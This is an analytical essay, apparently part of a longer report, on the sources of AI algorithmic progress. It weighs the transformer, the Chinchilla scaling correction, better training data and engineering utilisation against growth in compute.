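The view that scale explains most of the progress assumes that compute produced the gains and that the ideas were replaceable. Sutton's history fits this view well if growing compute keeps revealing methods that can use it. Crediting compute doesn't automatically support Clark's case for engineering, because investors and chipmakers are mostly responsible for a compute budget that grows 4.2× a year. Engineers deserve credit only to the extent that they made the larger runs possible or kept them efficient, and the compute-equivalent gains in these experiments do not measure that.

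The argument for new ideas depends on the transformer outperforming an LSTM on equal compute, and on other researchers having been unlikely to find a good substitute for it. Experiments support the first claim fairly well. Repeating them at larger scale would not settle the second, which is about what other researchers would have found.

Gundlach and colleagues credit rising compute with much of the measured progress, but in the same paper they suggest that future progress may depend on finding fundamentally new architectures, because refinements have added so little. These claims are compatible if ideas and compute are complements, but then the same history supports two quite different forecasts.

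Readers of the paper disagree about how quickly AI systems could improve their own methods without more hardware. In the discussion under *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, one commenter inferred that gains would be slow, because no improvement was very large apart from the two whose benefits grew with compute. Another replied that if two such changes produced 91% of the progress, nobody can say how much a third would add. The first commenter conceded that two cases are a small sample.

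## Were the transformer and Chinchilla scaling new ideas or good engineering?

Most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain came from two changes. Moving from LSTMs to transformers improved efficiency by about 352× at 2023 budgets, and the Chinchilla correction improved it by about 3.7×. Whether the evidence favours ideas or engineering therefore depends largely on how we classify these two changes.

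If a conceptual innovation is a change of method that tuning could not have produced, the transformer qualifies and Chinchilla scaling does not, since it is a better setting for an existing kind of model. But this definition is a poor guide to how hard either was to find. A team might find a new method by combining published parts and testing the result, while finding a better setting might require someone to doubt what the whole field believes. For each advance, it also helps to ask whether the parts already existed, whether the decisive step was a concept or an experiment, and whether other people would soon have found it anyway.

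### Attention before the transformer

The transformer came out of machine translation. The neural translation systems of 2014 used two recurrent networks, an encoder that read the source sentence and a decoder that wrote the translation. A recurrent network, such as an LSTM, keeps its memory in a list of numbers called the hidden state. It computes each word's hidden state from the previous word's, so it can't process the tenth word until it has processed the ninth.

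Neural translation designs changed quickly. According to *Incorporating Structural Alignment Biases into an Attentional Neural Translation Model* (2016), Kalchbrenner and Blunsom built the first fully neural translation model in 2013, with a convolutional encoder and a recurrent decoder. Sutskever and colleagues replaced the encoder with an LSTM a year later.

Early neural translation systems compressed every source sentence, long or short, into a list of numbers of the same fixed length. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this was a bottleneck. They let the decoder look back over the source sentence before writing each word and pick out the parts relevant to it. With this mechanism, called attention, their network matched the best of the older, phrase-based statistical systems at translating English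 into French. Quanta Magazine's *Is ‘Attention’ the Essence of Intelligence?* (2026) traces today's AI boom to this project, which Bahdanau worked on as a 23-year-old intern with no academic research experience.

Attention is a weighted average of information from the source words. The network scores how relevant each source word is to the word it is about to write, then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. It usually does this with a function called softmax, which turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Because every word gets some weight, a small change in a score always changes the output a little, so training can adjust the scores gradually.

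Over the next three years, nearly all systems with attention used it alongside a recurrent network. Attention weighted the network's hidden states, but the network still had to compute them one after another.

### What the 2017 paper removed and what it kept

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrent network and kept the attention. In their transformer, the words of a sentence attend to each other directly, which is called self-attention. Each token produces three lists of numbers: a query (what it is looking for), a key (what it offers to others) and a value (the information it passes on). The calculation is

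output = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) × *V*

where *Q*, *K* and *V* are tables holding the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and *d* is the length of each query and key. Multiplying *Q* by *K*ᵀ scores every token against every other token in a single operation.

The idea depended on small details such as the division by √*d*. If the numbers in a query and a key are random with a variance of one, their dot product has a variance of *d*. With *d* at 64, as in the base model, scores typically differ by around 8, so softmax puts almost all the weight on one token and hardly responds to training. Dividing by 8 brings the variance of the scores back to one.

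Vaswani and colleagues also ran eight attention calculations side by side in each layer, so that different ones could track different relationships between words. Nothing in the network now recorded word order, so they added sine waves as position markers. When they tried learned markers instead, the results were nearly identical.

Vaswani and colleagues took the rest from earlier work: the encoder and decoder, residual connections (which let a layer's input skip past it), layer normalization, dropout and the Adam optimizer. Self-attention was not new either. They list several earlier uses, including reading comprehension and summarization, and one system that used attention without a recurrent network. They believed theirs was the first model to rely entirely on self-attention for transduction, meaning tasks that turn one sequence into another.

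"Attention Is All You Need" tested the transformer on two standard translation tasks using BLEU, which scores a translation by its overlap with human ones. On English to German, the larger transformer scored 28.4, against 26.4 for the best earlier combination of several networks. On English to French, it scored 41.8, against 41.3 for the best combination and 40.6 for the best single network. It trained in 3.5 days on one machine with eight GPUs, the graphics chips used for most AI training. The smaller base model, which trained in 12 hours, also beat every earlier system on German, but on French it scored 38.1, below every rival in the comparison, so only the larger model had an advantage on that task.

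A note on the first page of "Attention Is All You Need" lists who did what. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention. Noam Shazeer contributed the scaling by √*d*, the parallel attention calculations and the position markers. Niki Parmar built and tuned "countless model variants", and Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez spent "countless long days" on a new codebase that greatly improved the results. The project started with one person's proposal but took a great deal of engineering to beat its rivals.

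### Why the design suited GPUs

A GPU is fast because it does thousands of multiplications at the same time. A recurrent network can't use this fully because it has to finish one word before starting the next. Developers can process many sentences at once, but fewer fit in memory when the texts are long. The transformer processes all the words of a sentence together, using matrix multiplication, for which programmers had already written highly optimized code.

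Vaswani and colleagues compare a single self-attention layer with a single recurrent layer. If a text has *n* tokens and each is represented by *w* numbers, self-attention takes on the order of *n*² × *w* operations, and a recurrent layer takes *n* × *w*². For a sentence of 50 tokens with *w* at 512, that is about 1.3 million operations against 13 million. The recurrent layer also has to work in 50 successive steps, while the attention layer needs a fixed number however long the sentence is. Once the text has more tokens than *w*, attention needs more operations than the recurrent layer, and at 5,000 tokens it needs roughly ten times as many.

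Transformers also shorten the path between distant words. For the first word of a text to affect the hundredth, a recurrent network has to carry the information through 99 updates, and each could lose it. In a transformer, the two words are one step apart. Consistent with this, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did but fell behind on later tokens.

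Gundlach and colleagues measured compute-equivalent gains by counting operations, without accounting for how quickly a chip can perform them. Their measurements therefore leave out the advantage of parallel training, which was the reason Vaswani and colleagues gave for removing recurrence.

### Could someone have built it earlier?

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports AI researcher Sholto Douglas's view that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. By 2017, Patel writes, many researchers already saw attention as a way to train in parallel and move information across long texts. Patel uses the case to argue that AI research mostly rewards persistence and the ability to connect existing ideas.

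The dates support a weaker version of this claim. In June 2015, two years before "Attention Is All You Need", attention and Adam were both available, but residual connections did not appear until December 2015 and layer normalization until July 2016. The examples of self-attention that the paper cites also date from 2016 or later. Someone inventing the transformer in 2015 would have had to invent these parts or find substitutes. Substitutes for residual connections existed, so this was perhaps possible, but all the parts had been available for only about a year when the transformer combined them.

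Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose laboratory produced the LSTM, puts the origin much earlier. He argues that a network he described in 1991 was already a transformer of a simplified kind. The algebra behind the claim is short. If we leave out softmax, the output for a query *q* is the sum of each value *v* multiplied by the match between its key *k* and the query:

Σ *v*(*k*ᵀ*q*) = (Σ *vk*ᵀ) *q*

The bracket on the right is a fixed-size table that the network can update by adding one product for each new token. In Schmidhuber's 1991 design, one network learned to make this sort of update to another's fast-changing weights.

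Schmidhuber's 1991 network is related to the transformer, but that doesn't show that the transformer existed in 1991. Without softmax, the network has to fit everything it has read into a fixed-size table, which is close to the bottleneck that attention removed in 2014. The standard transformer keeps every key and value, so its memory use grows with the text. If the essential idea was in print by 1991, as Schmidhuber claims, researchers still took 26 years to build a competitive system on it, although the computers of the 1990s were much too slow to show its benefits.

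Some commentators instead see the transformer as a clean break from earlier models. They argue that a few adjustments would not have turned a recurrent network into a transformer, and that the two families respond very differently to compute. Without the transformer, they think, a lab that spent millions of dollars on a giant recurrent model would have been disappointed and gone back to small ones, and the field would have stalled. The large gap that Gundlach and colleagues measured between LSTMs and transformers supports the claim about compute.

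The prediction of a stall is much harder to defend, because LSTMs with attention were already popular by 2017 and researchers were not going to stop there. Vaswani and colleagues name three rival designs (the Extended Neural GPU, ByteNet and ConvS2S) that also tried to avoid sequential computation, using convolutions to process words in parallel. The number of operations needed to connect two words grew linearly with the distance between them in ConvS2S and logarithmically in ByteNet. The groups behind these designs shared the transformer's goal but were pursuing a different solution. Someone would probably have tried attention alone within a few years, since one system had already done so on another task. This is a guess that no scaling experiment can check.

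Recurrent designs have also improved since then. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, carries a fixed-size state forward, but GPUs can compute it in parallel during training. In their tests it matched a strong transformer recipe at sizes up to roughly 1.3 billion parameters. xLSTM, a successor to the LSTM, followed in 2024, and its designers also reported competitive results. Gundlach and colleagues deliberately excluded such later variants from their baseline, so the gap they measured is between the transformer and the recurrent networks of 2017, and may not apply to recurrent networks in general.

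Models of 1.3 billion parameters are tiny by current standards, and these results don't show that a purely recurrent design would keep up at the frontier. They also don't show what would have happened without the transformer, since the new designs borrow many training methods that researchers worked out on transformers. But they weaken the idea that only attention could have made good use of the computing power of the following years. Removing the bottleneck of step-by-step computation may have mattered as much as attention.

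### Two rules for spending a compute budget

The Chinchilla correction began with the practical question of how a lab should divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training text. Training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. A model that is too small can't learn all it could from the text, and one that is too large doesn't train on enough text to set its parameters well.

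Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, gave the first influential answer to how language models should divide training compute between parameters and text. They concluded that the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the number of tokens as compute to the power 0.27. With ten times the compute, a lab should make the model about 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data", they wrote. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that both should grow at the same rate, so a lab with ten times the compute should use about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting rule of thumb, about 20 tokens per parameter.

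Take the budget that DeepMind spent on Gopher, its largest language model before Chinchilla, which was 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP. The formula from Kaplan and colleagues is

parameters = 1.3 billion × *P*^0.73

where *P* is compute in petaflop-days, units of 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. They adjust *P* for the size of the batches of text, and training at the efficient batch size takes twice the adjusted amount, so only half the budget goes into the formula. Half of Gopher's budget is about 3,330 petaflop-days. Raised to the power 0.73, that is 373, which gives a model of 485 billion parameters. The budget then covers 5.76 × 10^23 / (6 × 485 billion), or about 198 billion tokens.

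With 20 tokens per parameter, compute is 6 × 20 × (parameters)². Dividing the budget by 120 and taking the square root gives a model with 69 billion parameters, trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated 67 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens, and they built Chinchilla close to those figures.

The table compares the two rules with what DeepMind did. The last two columns use the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues to predict how far above the floor each model's loss would be. One column uses their original constants, and the other uses constants from *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that also disputed their confidence intervals.

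| | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Excess loss, original constants | Excess loss, re-estimated constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's rule | 485 billion | 198 billion | 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

A lab following Kaplan's rule would need 3.4 to 5.4 times as much compute, depending on the constants, to match the best split of its budget between model size and training data. Gopher was also too large for its budget, but by less than the rule recommended, and it needed roughly 2 to 3 times as much compute as a model with the best split. Gundlach and colleagues note that nobody knows which recipe many developers followed. If Gopher is typical, the gain from switching to Chinchilla scaling was smaller in practice than the 3.4 to 5.4 times calculated from Kaplan's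 rule.

The real models differed about as much as we would expect from the formula. On the 57 subjects of MMLU, Chinchilla answered 67.6% of questions correctly, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. On BIG-bench, another broad collection of tasks, it averaged 65.1% to Gopher's 54.4%. It was also much cheaper to run because it had a quarter of the parameters.

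This comparison covers one pair of models, and DeepMind also gave Chinchilla a slightly different tokenizer and mix of text, and a better version of the Adam optimizer. Because Chinchilla was trained on over four times as much text, its training data was also more likely to include some of the test passages, so Hoffmann and colleagues put more weight on tests where this was less of a concern.

### Where the first rule went wrong

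Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between their scaling results and those of Kaplan and colleagues to the learning-rate schedule, but later experiments found that this explanation was mostly wrong. Kaplan and colleagues had set the schedule for every run as if it would last for about 130 billion tokens, then measured the loss at earlier points. The explanation was plausible because a model stopped early on such a schedule never reaches the final phase of small adjustments, so short runs look worse than they should.

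Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, recreated the original result and then removed the suspected errors one at a time, over more than 900 training runs. They tracked the exponent for how fast the best model size grows with compute. Before any corrections, it was 0.84 on web text, close to the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had found before adjusting for batch size.

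| Correction | Exponent afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (the 2020 set-up) | 0.84 |
| Count the compute used by the network's last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, with no decay schedule | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It accounts for a small share of a large model's compute, but leaving it out of the count understated the compute of the smallest models by around 90%. This made the best model size appear to grow faster with the compute budget than it does.

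*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Kaplan and colleagues had left embedding parameters, the tables that convert tokens into numbers, out of their counts because this made their curves cleaner. Pearce and Song took the Chinchilla formula, removed the embeddings, restricted it to the model sizes used in 2020 and fitted a curve. The exponent was 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's published 0.73. They also trained a few tiny models and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 without the embeddings.

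Warmup is the opening phase of training, in which the adjustments to the model start small and grow. Kaplan and colleagues used a 3,000-step warmup for every model, which took about 1.6 billion tokens. For a small model with a small computing budget, the best total amount of text was sometimes less than that, so the warmup forced such models to train on too much text. As a result, the best amount of text appeared to increase very little as budgets grew.

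These mistakes were errors in bookkeeping and tuning, not a false theory of how networks learn. Porian and colleagues found that correcting them lowered the loss considerably in small models but only marginally in larger ones. Many of the 2020 runs by Kaplan and colleagues used fewer than 100 million parameters, so much of their data came from the sizes where the experiments were least reliable. Labs then extrapolated the fitted curve to models hundreds of times bigger.

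Kaplan and colleagues had warned that their rules must eventually fail, because the amount of text they recommended grew too slowly to be consistent with another of their formulas. They estimated that the conflict would become serious at around 10,000 petaflop-days, give or take a factor of ten. Gopher's training compute was well inside that range.

### Why the gain grew, and why it took so long to find

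Repeating the Gopher calculation at other budgets shows why the mistake was easy to miss. The ranges come from the two sets of constants.

| Budget (FLOP) | Size under Kaplan's rule | Best size under the Chinchilla formula | Gain from the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 0.9 billion | 0.8–0.9 billion | 1.0× |
| 10^22 | 25 billion | 6–9 billion | 1.4–1.8× |
| 5.76 × 10^23 (Gopher) | 485 billion | 40–72 billion | 3.4–5.4× |
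| 10^25 | 3.9 trillion | 150–310 billion | 8–16× |

At 10^20 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives 22 tokens per parameter, very close to the ratio DeepMind later recommended. Above that, Kaplan's rule gives models that are too big, by a further factor of about 1.7 with each tenfold increase in compute.

Loss is not very sensitive to moderate errors in model size. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute. The penalty is small at first and grows faster once the model is many times too large. At that point, nearly all the excess loss comes from the shortage of training text, and the gain from fixing it increases roughly as the square root of compute. The gain therefore stays below 10× up to somewhere between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, but has no upper limit. These figures are approximate because they depend on the constants and the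 adjustment for batch size. For example, Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives a gain of about 3.4× at 10^22 FLOP, and they find that the gain is below 10× across much of the range that developers use.

The measurement takes a lot of compute for the same reason. At 3 × 10^21 FLOP, the largest budget in one of Hoffmann and colleagues' main experiments, the formula predicts that models trained by the two rules would differ in loss by only 0.015 to 0.03. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the random starting point alone changes the loss by about 0.02. A lab that trained one model by each rule at that scale could easily have seen no clear difference.

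Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best model size for a given amount of compute in three ways. First, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes at each. The loss fell and then rose again as the models got larger, and the size with the lowest loss was the best for that budget. They also took the lowest loss along many training curves, and fitted a formula to all the final results. The three methods estimated that the best size grows as compute raised to the power of 0.49, 0.50 and 0.46, respectively. To check the prediction, they then trained a model with as much compute as Gopher.

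In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes adds this expense to his argument that the error mattered little until training runs became very large. He is mostly right, but labs took somewhat longer to find the mistake than he suggests. GPT-3, released in 2020, was trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and at that budget the rule's handicap was already around threefold. Porian and colleagues write that the 2020 rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Until 2022, labs kept training very large models, including one with 530 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens.

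### How the two cases score

| | Transformer | Chinchilla scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Did the parts exist? | Yes, nearly all by late 2016 | Yes, all of them |
| What was the decisive step? | A concept, followed by heavy tuning | An experiment |
| Would others soon have found it? | Probably, within a few years | Yes, once a lab paid for the runs |

Chinchilla scaling counts as engineering on all three tests. Kaplan and colleagues had already asked the question and proposed a way to answer it. Hoffmann and colleagues answered it better by using larger runs and more careful accounting, which required an unusually large budget but no new kind of model.

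The decision to run the Chinchilla study is harder to call routine. Someone at DeepMind had to suspect that a rule the leading labs were following was wrong, and judge that checking it was worth hundreds of training runs. That choice took research taste, and an engineer who scaled up the accepted recipe and fixed whatever broke would not have made it, because Gopher worked well. Only a comparison with a model nobody had built could show that Gopher was the wrong size.

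The tests give different answers for the transformer. Judged by its parts, it was a skilful combination of published techniques, and Douglas is right that a well-read researcher could have put it together somewhat earlier. But the decisive step was to drop recurrence, which every leading translation system either relied on or had replaced with convolutions, and to bet that attention could do the job alone. Tuning an LSTM with attention would never have led to that step, because each improvement would have made the recurrent part more useful and harder to give up.

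The least certain question is whether someone else would soon have found an equivalent to the transformer, and it matters most to people who want to credit growing compute. The rival convolutional models show that several groups were already trying to replace recurrence so that they could train in parallel. Mamba suggests that attention wasn't the only alternative that could have worked. A reasonable guess is that the field would have had something about as good a few years later, which would make the transformer a real idea that came only a little early. Even a short lead could have been valuable, since budgets were growing about fourfold a year and each year of delay would have meant spending them on a worse method.

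## How much of the progress came from better data?

Besides adopting the transformer and adjusting the amount of training text after Chinchilla, developers have changed what the text contains. GPT-2 learned mostly from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while recent models learn from filtered web text, exercises written by other models and answers from paid experts. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, so their results don't show how much of the progress came from better data.

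Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, thinks better data explains a large part of what people call algorithmic progress. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, he compares Qwen3, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025, with Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Qwen3 performs far better, although the two models have practically identical architectures and training set-ups. Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to the training text. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of synthetic maths, code and multiple-choice questions similar to what benchmarks test. He suspects that Llama 2 would still do better on obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody tests.

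The comparison doesn't isolate data quality. Qwen3's datasets are also bigger, as Millidge says, and training on more text takes more compute. The two models had different post-training too. A cleaner test would be to train a model with GPT-4's compute on text only as good as GPT-3's training data. Millidge expects such a model to do substantially worse than GPT-4 on every benchmark, but he thinks nobody has released one and probably nobody has trained one. Without that test, people can easily credit scale with gains that came from data.

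AI labs' spending on data is indirect evidence of how much it contributes to progress. Millidge puts the yearly revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply training data, at around $1 billion each, mostly from big AI labs as far as he can tell. Labs pay doctors and people with PhDs to write questions and worked answers. Epoch AI says OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including simulated environments for reinforcement learning. Labs clearly think this data is worth buying, but their budgets don't show how much compute it saves.

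### What the tests reward

Millidge compares the recent gains to the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores from one generation to the next. A pupil who has prepared for an exam for years will beat an equally able pupil who has never seen one. According to the Interconnects newsletter article *State of play of AI progress*, staff at AI labs commonly make new data that looks very similar to public evaluations. Benchmark scores may therefore rise faster than usefulness. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's article, thinks this calls for only slightly more scepticism, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

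How much better data can explain also depends on the test used to measure progress. Ho and colleagues based their eight-month halving time on how well models predict Wikipedia articles and old newspaper text. Training on millions of maths exercises would probably do little to improve those predictions, so Millidge's argument applies much better to estimates based on benchmarks. For the same reason, the 3× gain from better datasets that Gundlach and colleagues took from the literature may not help explain the 22,000× gain, which is measured in loss.

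### Distillation and synthetic data

In ordinary pretraining, a model is trained to predict only the word that the writer chose, such as "tea" after "she poured herself a cup of". In distillation, developers train a smaller model, the student, to match the probabilities that a large model, the teacher, gives to the possible next words. The teacher might give "tea" a probability of 45%, "coffee" 40% and "water" 5%. The student then learns from a single example that "coffee" was nearly as likely as "tea", which it would otherwise have to learn from many texts.

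DistilBERT, an early demonstration from 2019, is a smaller copy of Google's language model BERT. Epoch AI reports that it kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. The 3% doesn't include the compute used to train BERT, which had to be trained first. At that rate, a lab that trains both a teacher (the original model) and one student (the smaller copy) uses 103% of the teacher's training compute. If it trains ten students, the average per student, including a share of the teacher's compute, falls to 13%.

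Developers can also have the teacher write text for the student to train on. This doesn't require access to the teacher's probabilities, so a company can train its model on answers collected from a rival's. Millidge cites Microsoft's Phi models, which trained largely on synthetic text, as evidence that performance has risen substantially at a fixed size and amount of compute. Small models distilled from the largest ones improve as the largest ones do. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests that distillation is the main reason the cost of running a model of a given quality has been falling about 3× a year.

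Epoch AI's article gives a reason to doubt that distillation explains most of the measured progress in training. Some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. But Ho thinks better data accounts for most of the improvement. The studies' results include gains from filtering and expert data, so they are weak evidence about the effect of better data as a whole.

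It is also hard to know which models to exclude. In September 2026, Patel interviewed OpenAI co-founder John Schulman and two others for *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. According to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远*, a Chinese news summary of the discussion, Schulman worried that so many open models distil Anthropic's Claude that they all write like it. If he is right, some models in those studies may be distilled without the researchers knowing.

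In the same discussion, Millidge said people had badly underrated mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning. He thinks training on synthetic reasoning data at this stage gets a model about 80% of the way to its final version. If he is right, much of the credit for recent reasoning models should shift from reinforcement learning to data. But this is a practitioner's estimate, and we can't convert it into a compute-equivalent gain without knowing how much compute a model would need to get equally far on ordinary text.

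### Swapping the datasets

Millidge proposed training a 2022 design and a 2025 design on both 2022 data and 2025 data, with the same compute each time. He would bet heavily that the data matters more than the design. Researchers had already compared datasets without also comparing designs. In *DataComp-LM* (2024), Li and colleagues claimed a gain of about 10× for their new dataset. Gundlach and colleagues' allowance of 3× therefore reflects the spread among older web datasets, not the best recent one.

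The experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* comes closest to Millidge's proposal. Patel and Han chose one published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, starting with GPT-2's recipe and OpenWebText, an imitation of GPT-2's training text. They trained models with combinations of recipe and dataset, using up to 10^19 FLOP, looked for the best balance of parameters and text for each combination, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data gave a gain of 12.0× and better recipes gave 3.7×.

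Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. If so, the gains should multiply to about 44×. However, they also report that changing both together improved efficiency by only 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, so the gains overlap considerably when measured in compute. Data accounts for 92% of the joint gain on a logarithmic scale if we count it first and 52% if we count it second, for an average of 72%. Most of the gain therefore came from data, though the size of its share depends on the order.

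This still makes data a modest part of the total. If training compute grew 5× a year, as Epoch AI estimates for frontier models, these figures imply that compute accounts for about 78% of the growth in effective compute, data for 16% and model recipes for 6%. The figures cover only small pretraining runs. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data or text from paid experts, and most of their datasets are drawn from Common Crawl, the same public archive of web pages. They also warn that a different set of benchmarks, such as coding tests, would give very different numbers.

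### Does filtering still help large models?

Patel and Han doubt that their 12× figure would hold at the frontier, partly because a small model has little capacity, so developers have to choose its training text carefully. A large model can absorb poor text and still learn from the useful parts.

The other reason is that strict filtering leaves too little text for large models. At 10^19 FLOP and 20 tokens per parameter, a model has about 290 million parameters and trains on about 6 billion tokens. OpenWebText contains about 9 billion, so no text has to be repeated. Training Chinchilla on its 1.4 trillion tokens would have required about 155 passes over the same dataset. Patel and Han write that, in practice, dozens of passes over excellent text work less well than one pass over a larger, more ordinary collection.

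The shortage is worse for current models. Patel and Han say that labs train frontier models on up to 100 times more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends for their size, or as many as 2,000 tokens per parameter, because smaller models are cheaper to run. But the argument about spare capacity is weaker for these models, because they have far fewer parameters per training token than the models in the experiment.

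*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a paper cited by Forethought, finds that filtering improves performance at small amounts of compute, but that the benefit shrinks as compute grows until no filtering works best. The transformer's gain, by contrast, grows with scale. Experiments on small models therefore underestimate the benefit of the transformer and overestimate that of strict filtering.

One result from Patel and Han may fit the same pattern. In their tests, The Pile, a collection from 22 sources that include research papers, computer code and legal opinions, did much worse than OpenWebText. They expect The Pile to do better than OpenWebText at larger scales because it contains much more text, but they did not run larger models to check.

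These results concern filtering, and other improvements to data may behave differently. For example, a worked solution from a mathematician adds information that the web may not contain. Ho suggests that better data could make the scaling curve steeper, and he thinks it probably explains the part of the recent improvement that scale-dependent methods don't explain. Nobody has published an experiment that measures this at frontier scale.

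### GPT-2's performance for $73

Nanochat, a small model that Andrej Karpathy trained to GPT-2's level, provides real training costs for checking these estimates. It matches GPT-2 on CORE, a set of tests from DataComp-LM. To calculate GPT-2's cost, Karpathy assumes 32 of Google's AI chips running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each, while nanochat takes three hours on a machine with eight Nvidia chips. Byrnes split the 600-fold fall in cost into four factors, only one of which rests on published data.

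| Cause | Factor | Share on a log scale | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 28% | Trend published by Epoch AI |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | 25% | Guess |
| Optimization for the hardware | 2.5× | 14% | Guess |
| Better data | 8× | 33% | Guess |

The hardware figure comes from Epoch AI's estimate that the computation a dollar buys has grown 30% a year, or about 6.3× over seven years. This is a general trend, not a measurement of these particular chips. The other three factors only have to multiply to about 100, so many combinations would fit the costs equally well. For example, data could be 4× and learning algorithms 10×, which would lower data's share from 33% to 22%.

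Patel and Han's experiment helps narrow the range, since it also starts from GPT-2's recipe and an imitation of its training text. Their separate gains for recipes and data multiply to 44×, close to the 40× that Byrnes's guesses imply for learning algorithms and data. But the gain from changing both together was only 15×, which would leave almost 7× for optimization instead of 2.5×. That is possible, since newer chips probably suit transformers better in ways their advertised speed doesn't fully show, as Byrnes notes. The two set-ups differ too much for us to tell which estimate is more accurate.

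The choice of test probably also makes the contribution of better data look larger. Nanochat trains on FineWeb-Edu, which its makers selected for educational content, and CORE tests knowledge and reasoning. GPT-2's developers could not have chosen their text with CORE in mind, because DataComp-LM introduced it five years later. Byrnes says he would be shocked if the better text had not played a major role. Its contribution might be much smaller on a test of how well the models predict ordinary web pages.

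### Engineering, ideas or bought labour?

Much data work looks like Jack Clark's loop of trying variations and keeping what works. A team changes a filter or the proportions of code and prose, trains small models and compares the results. Patel and Han relay AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that automated researchers could test many such improvements this way. By the rough shares above, engineering could account for up to 22% of the growth in effective compute since 2019 if it includes all data work, but at most 6% if data counts as a form of scale.

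Distillation, which trains one model on another model's probabilities, meets the definition of a conceptual innovation because tuning a model that learns from written text would not have produced it. The same may be true of training a classifier to predict which documents will improve a model, as the makers of some recent datasets have done. But a lab that distils its tenth model is applying a known method, so counting every gain from synthetic data as a new idea would exaggerate how often researchers have needed one.

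Expert answers fit neither description well. A lab that pays a thousand doctors to write out their reasoning is buying labour, much as it buys chips. Its staff have to decide what to ask for and check the results, but the knowledge comes from the doctors. Millidge compares this to the expert systems of earlier decades, in which programmers wrote specialists' knowledge into software as rules. Now the specialists supply examples, and the model learns the patterns in training. He became slightly more doubtful that human-level AI is close, because a system that still needs so many examples seems to lack some core ability to learn.

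Paying people to produce data weakens the case for engineering without strengthening the case for new ideas. The need for such data is also a problem for automated research, because an AI system that programs well doesn't necessarily know what a specialist knows. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* says this need could slow progress. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) says it would slow progress but probably wouldn't stop progress from accelerating.

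Millidge expects the balance between data and algorithms to shift, and thinks algorithms could contribute more as the easy gains from data run out. In his account, core training methods barely changed from 2022 to 2024, while developers scaled up and improved their training text. By 2025 he saw larger changes to architectures, wider use of the optimizer Muon, and reinforcement learning starting to work. Patel and Han see a similar limit on data, because developers can filter a fixed stock of web text only so far. Their experiment doesn't show whether synthetic text can replace web text.

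## What has engineering contributed that efficiency estimates miss?

Better data and better architectures reduce the number of operations it takes to train a good model. Much of a lab's engineering instead makes the same operations run faster, or makes it possible to finish a run that would otherwise crash or not fit in memory. An estimate of algorithmic progress that counts only FLOP leaves out this work.

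The time a run takes depends on four quantities:

training time = training compute / (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the chips' advertised peak speed that a run achieves. Chips lose the rest mostly while waiting for data from memory or from each other. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), each chip performed about 400 trillion useful operations a second, or 41% of its peak. At that speed, 16,384 chips would finish the run in about 67 days. At 20% utilisation, they would need about 136 days for the same number of FLOP.

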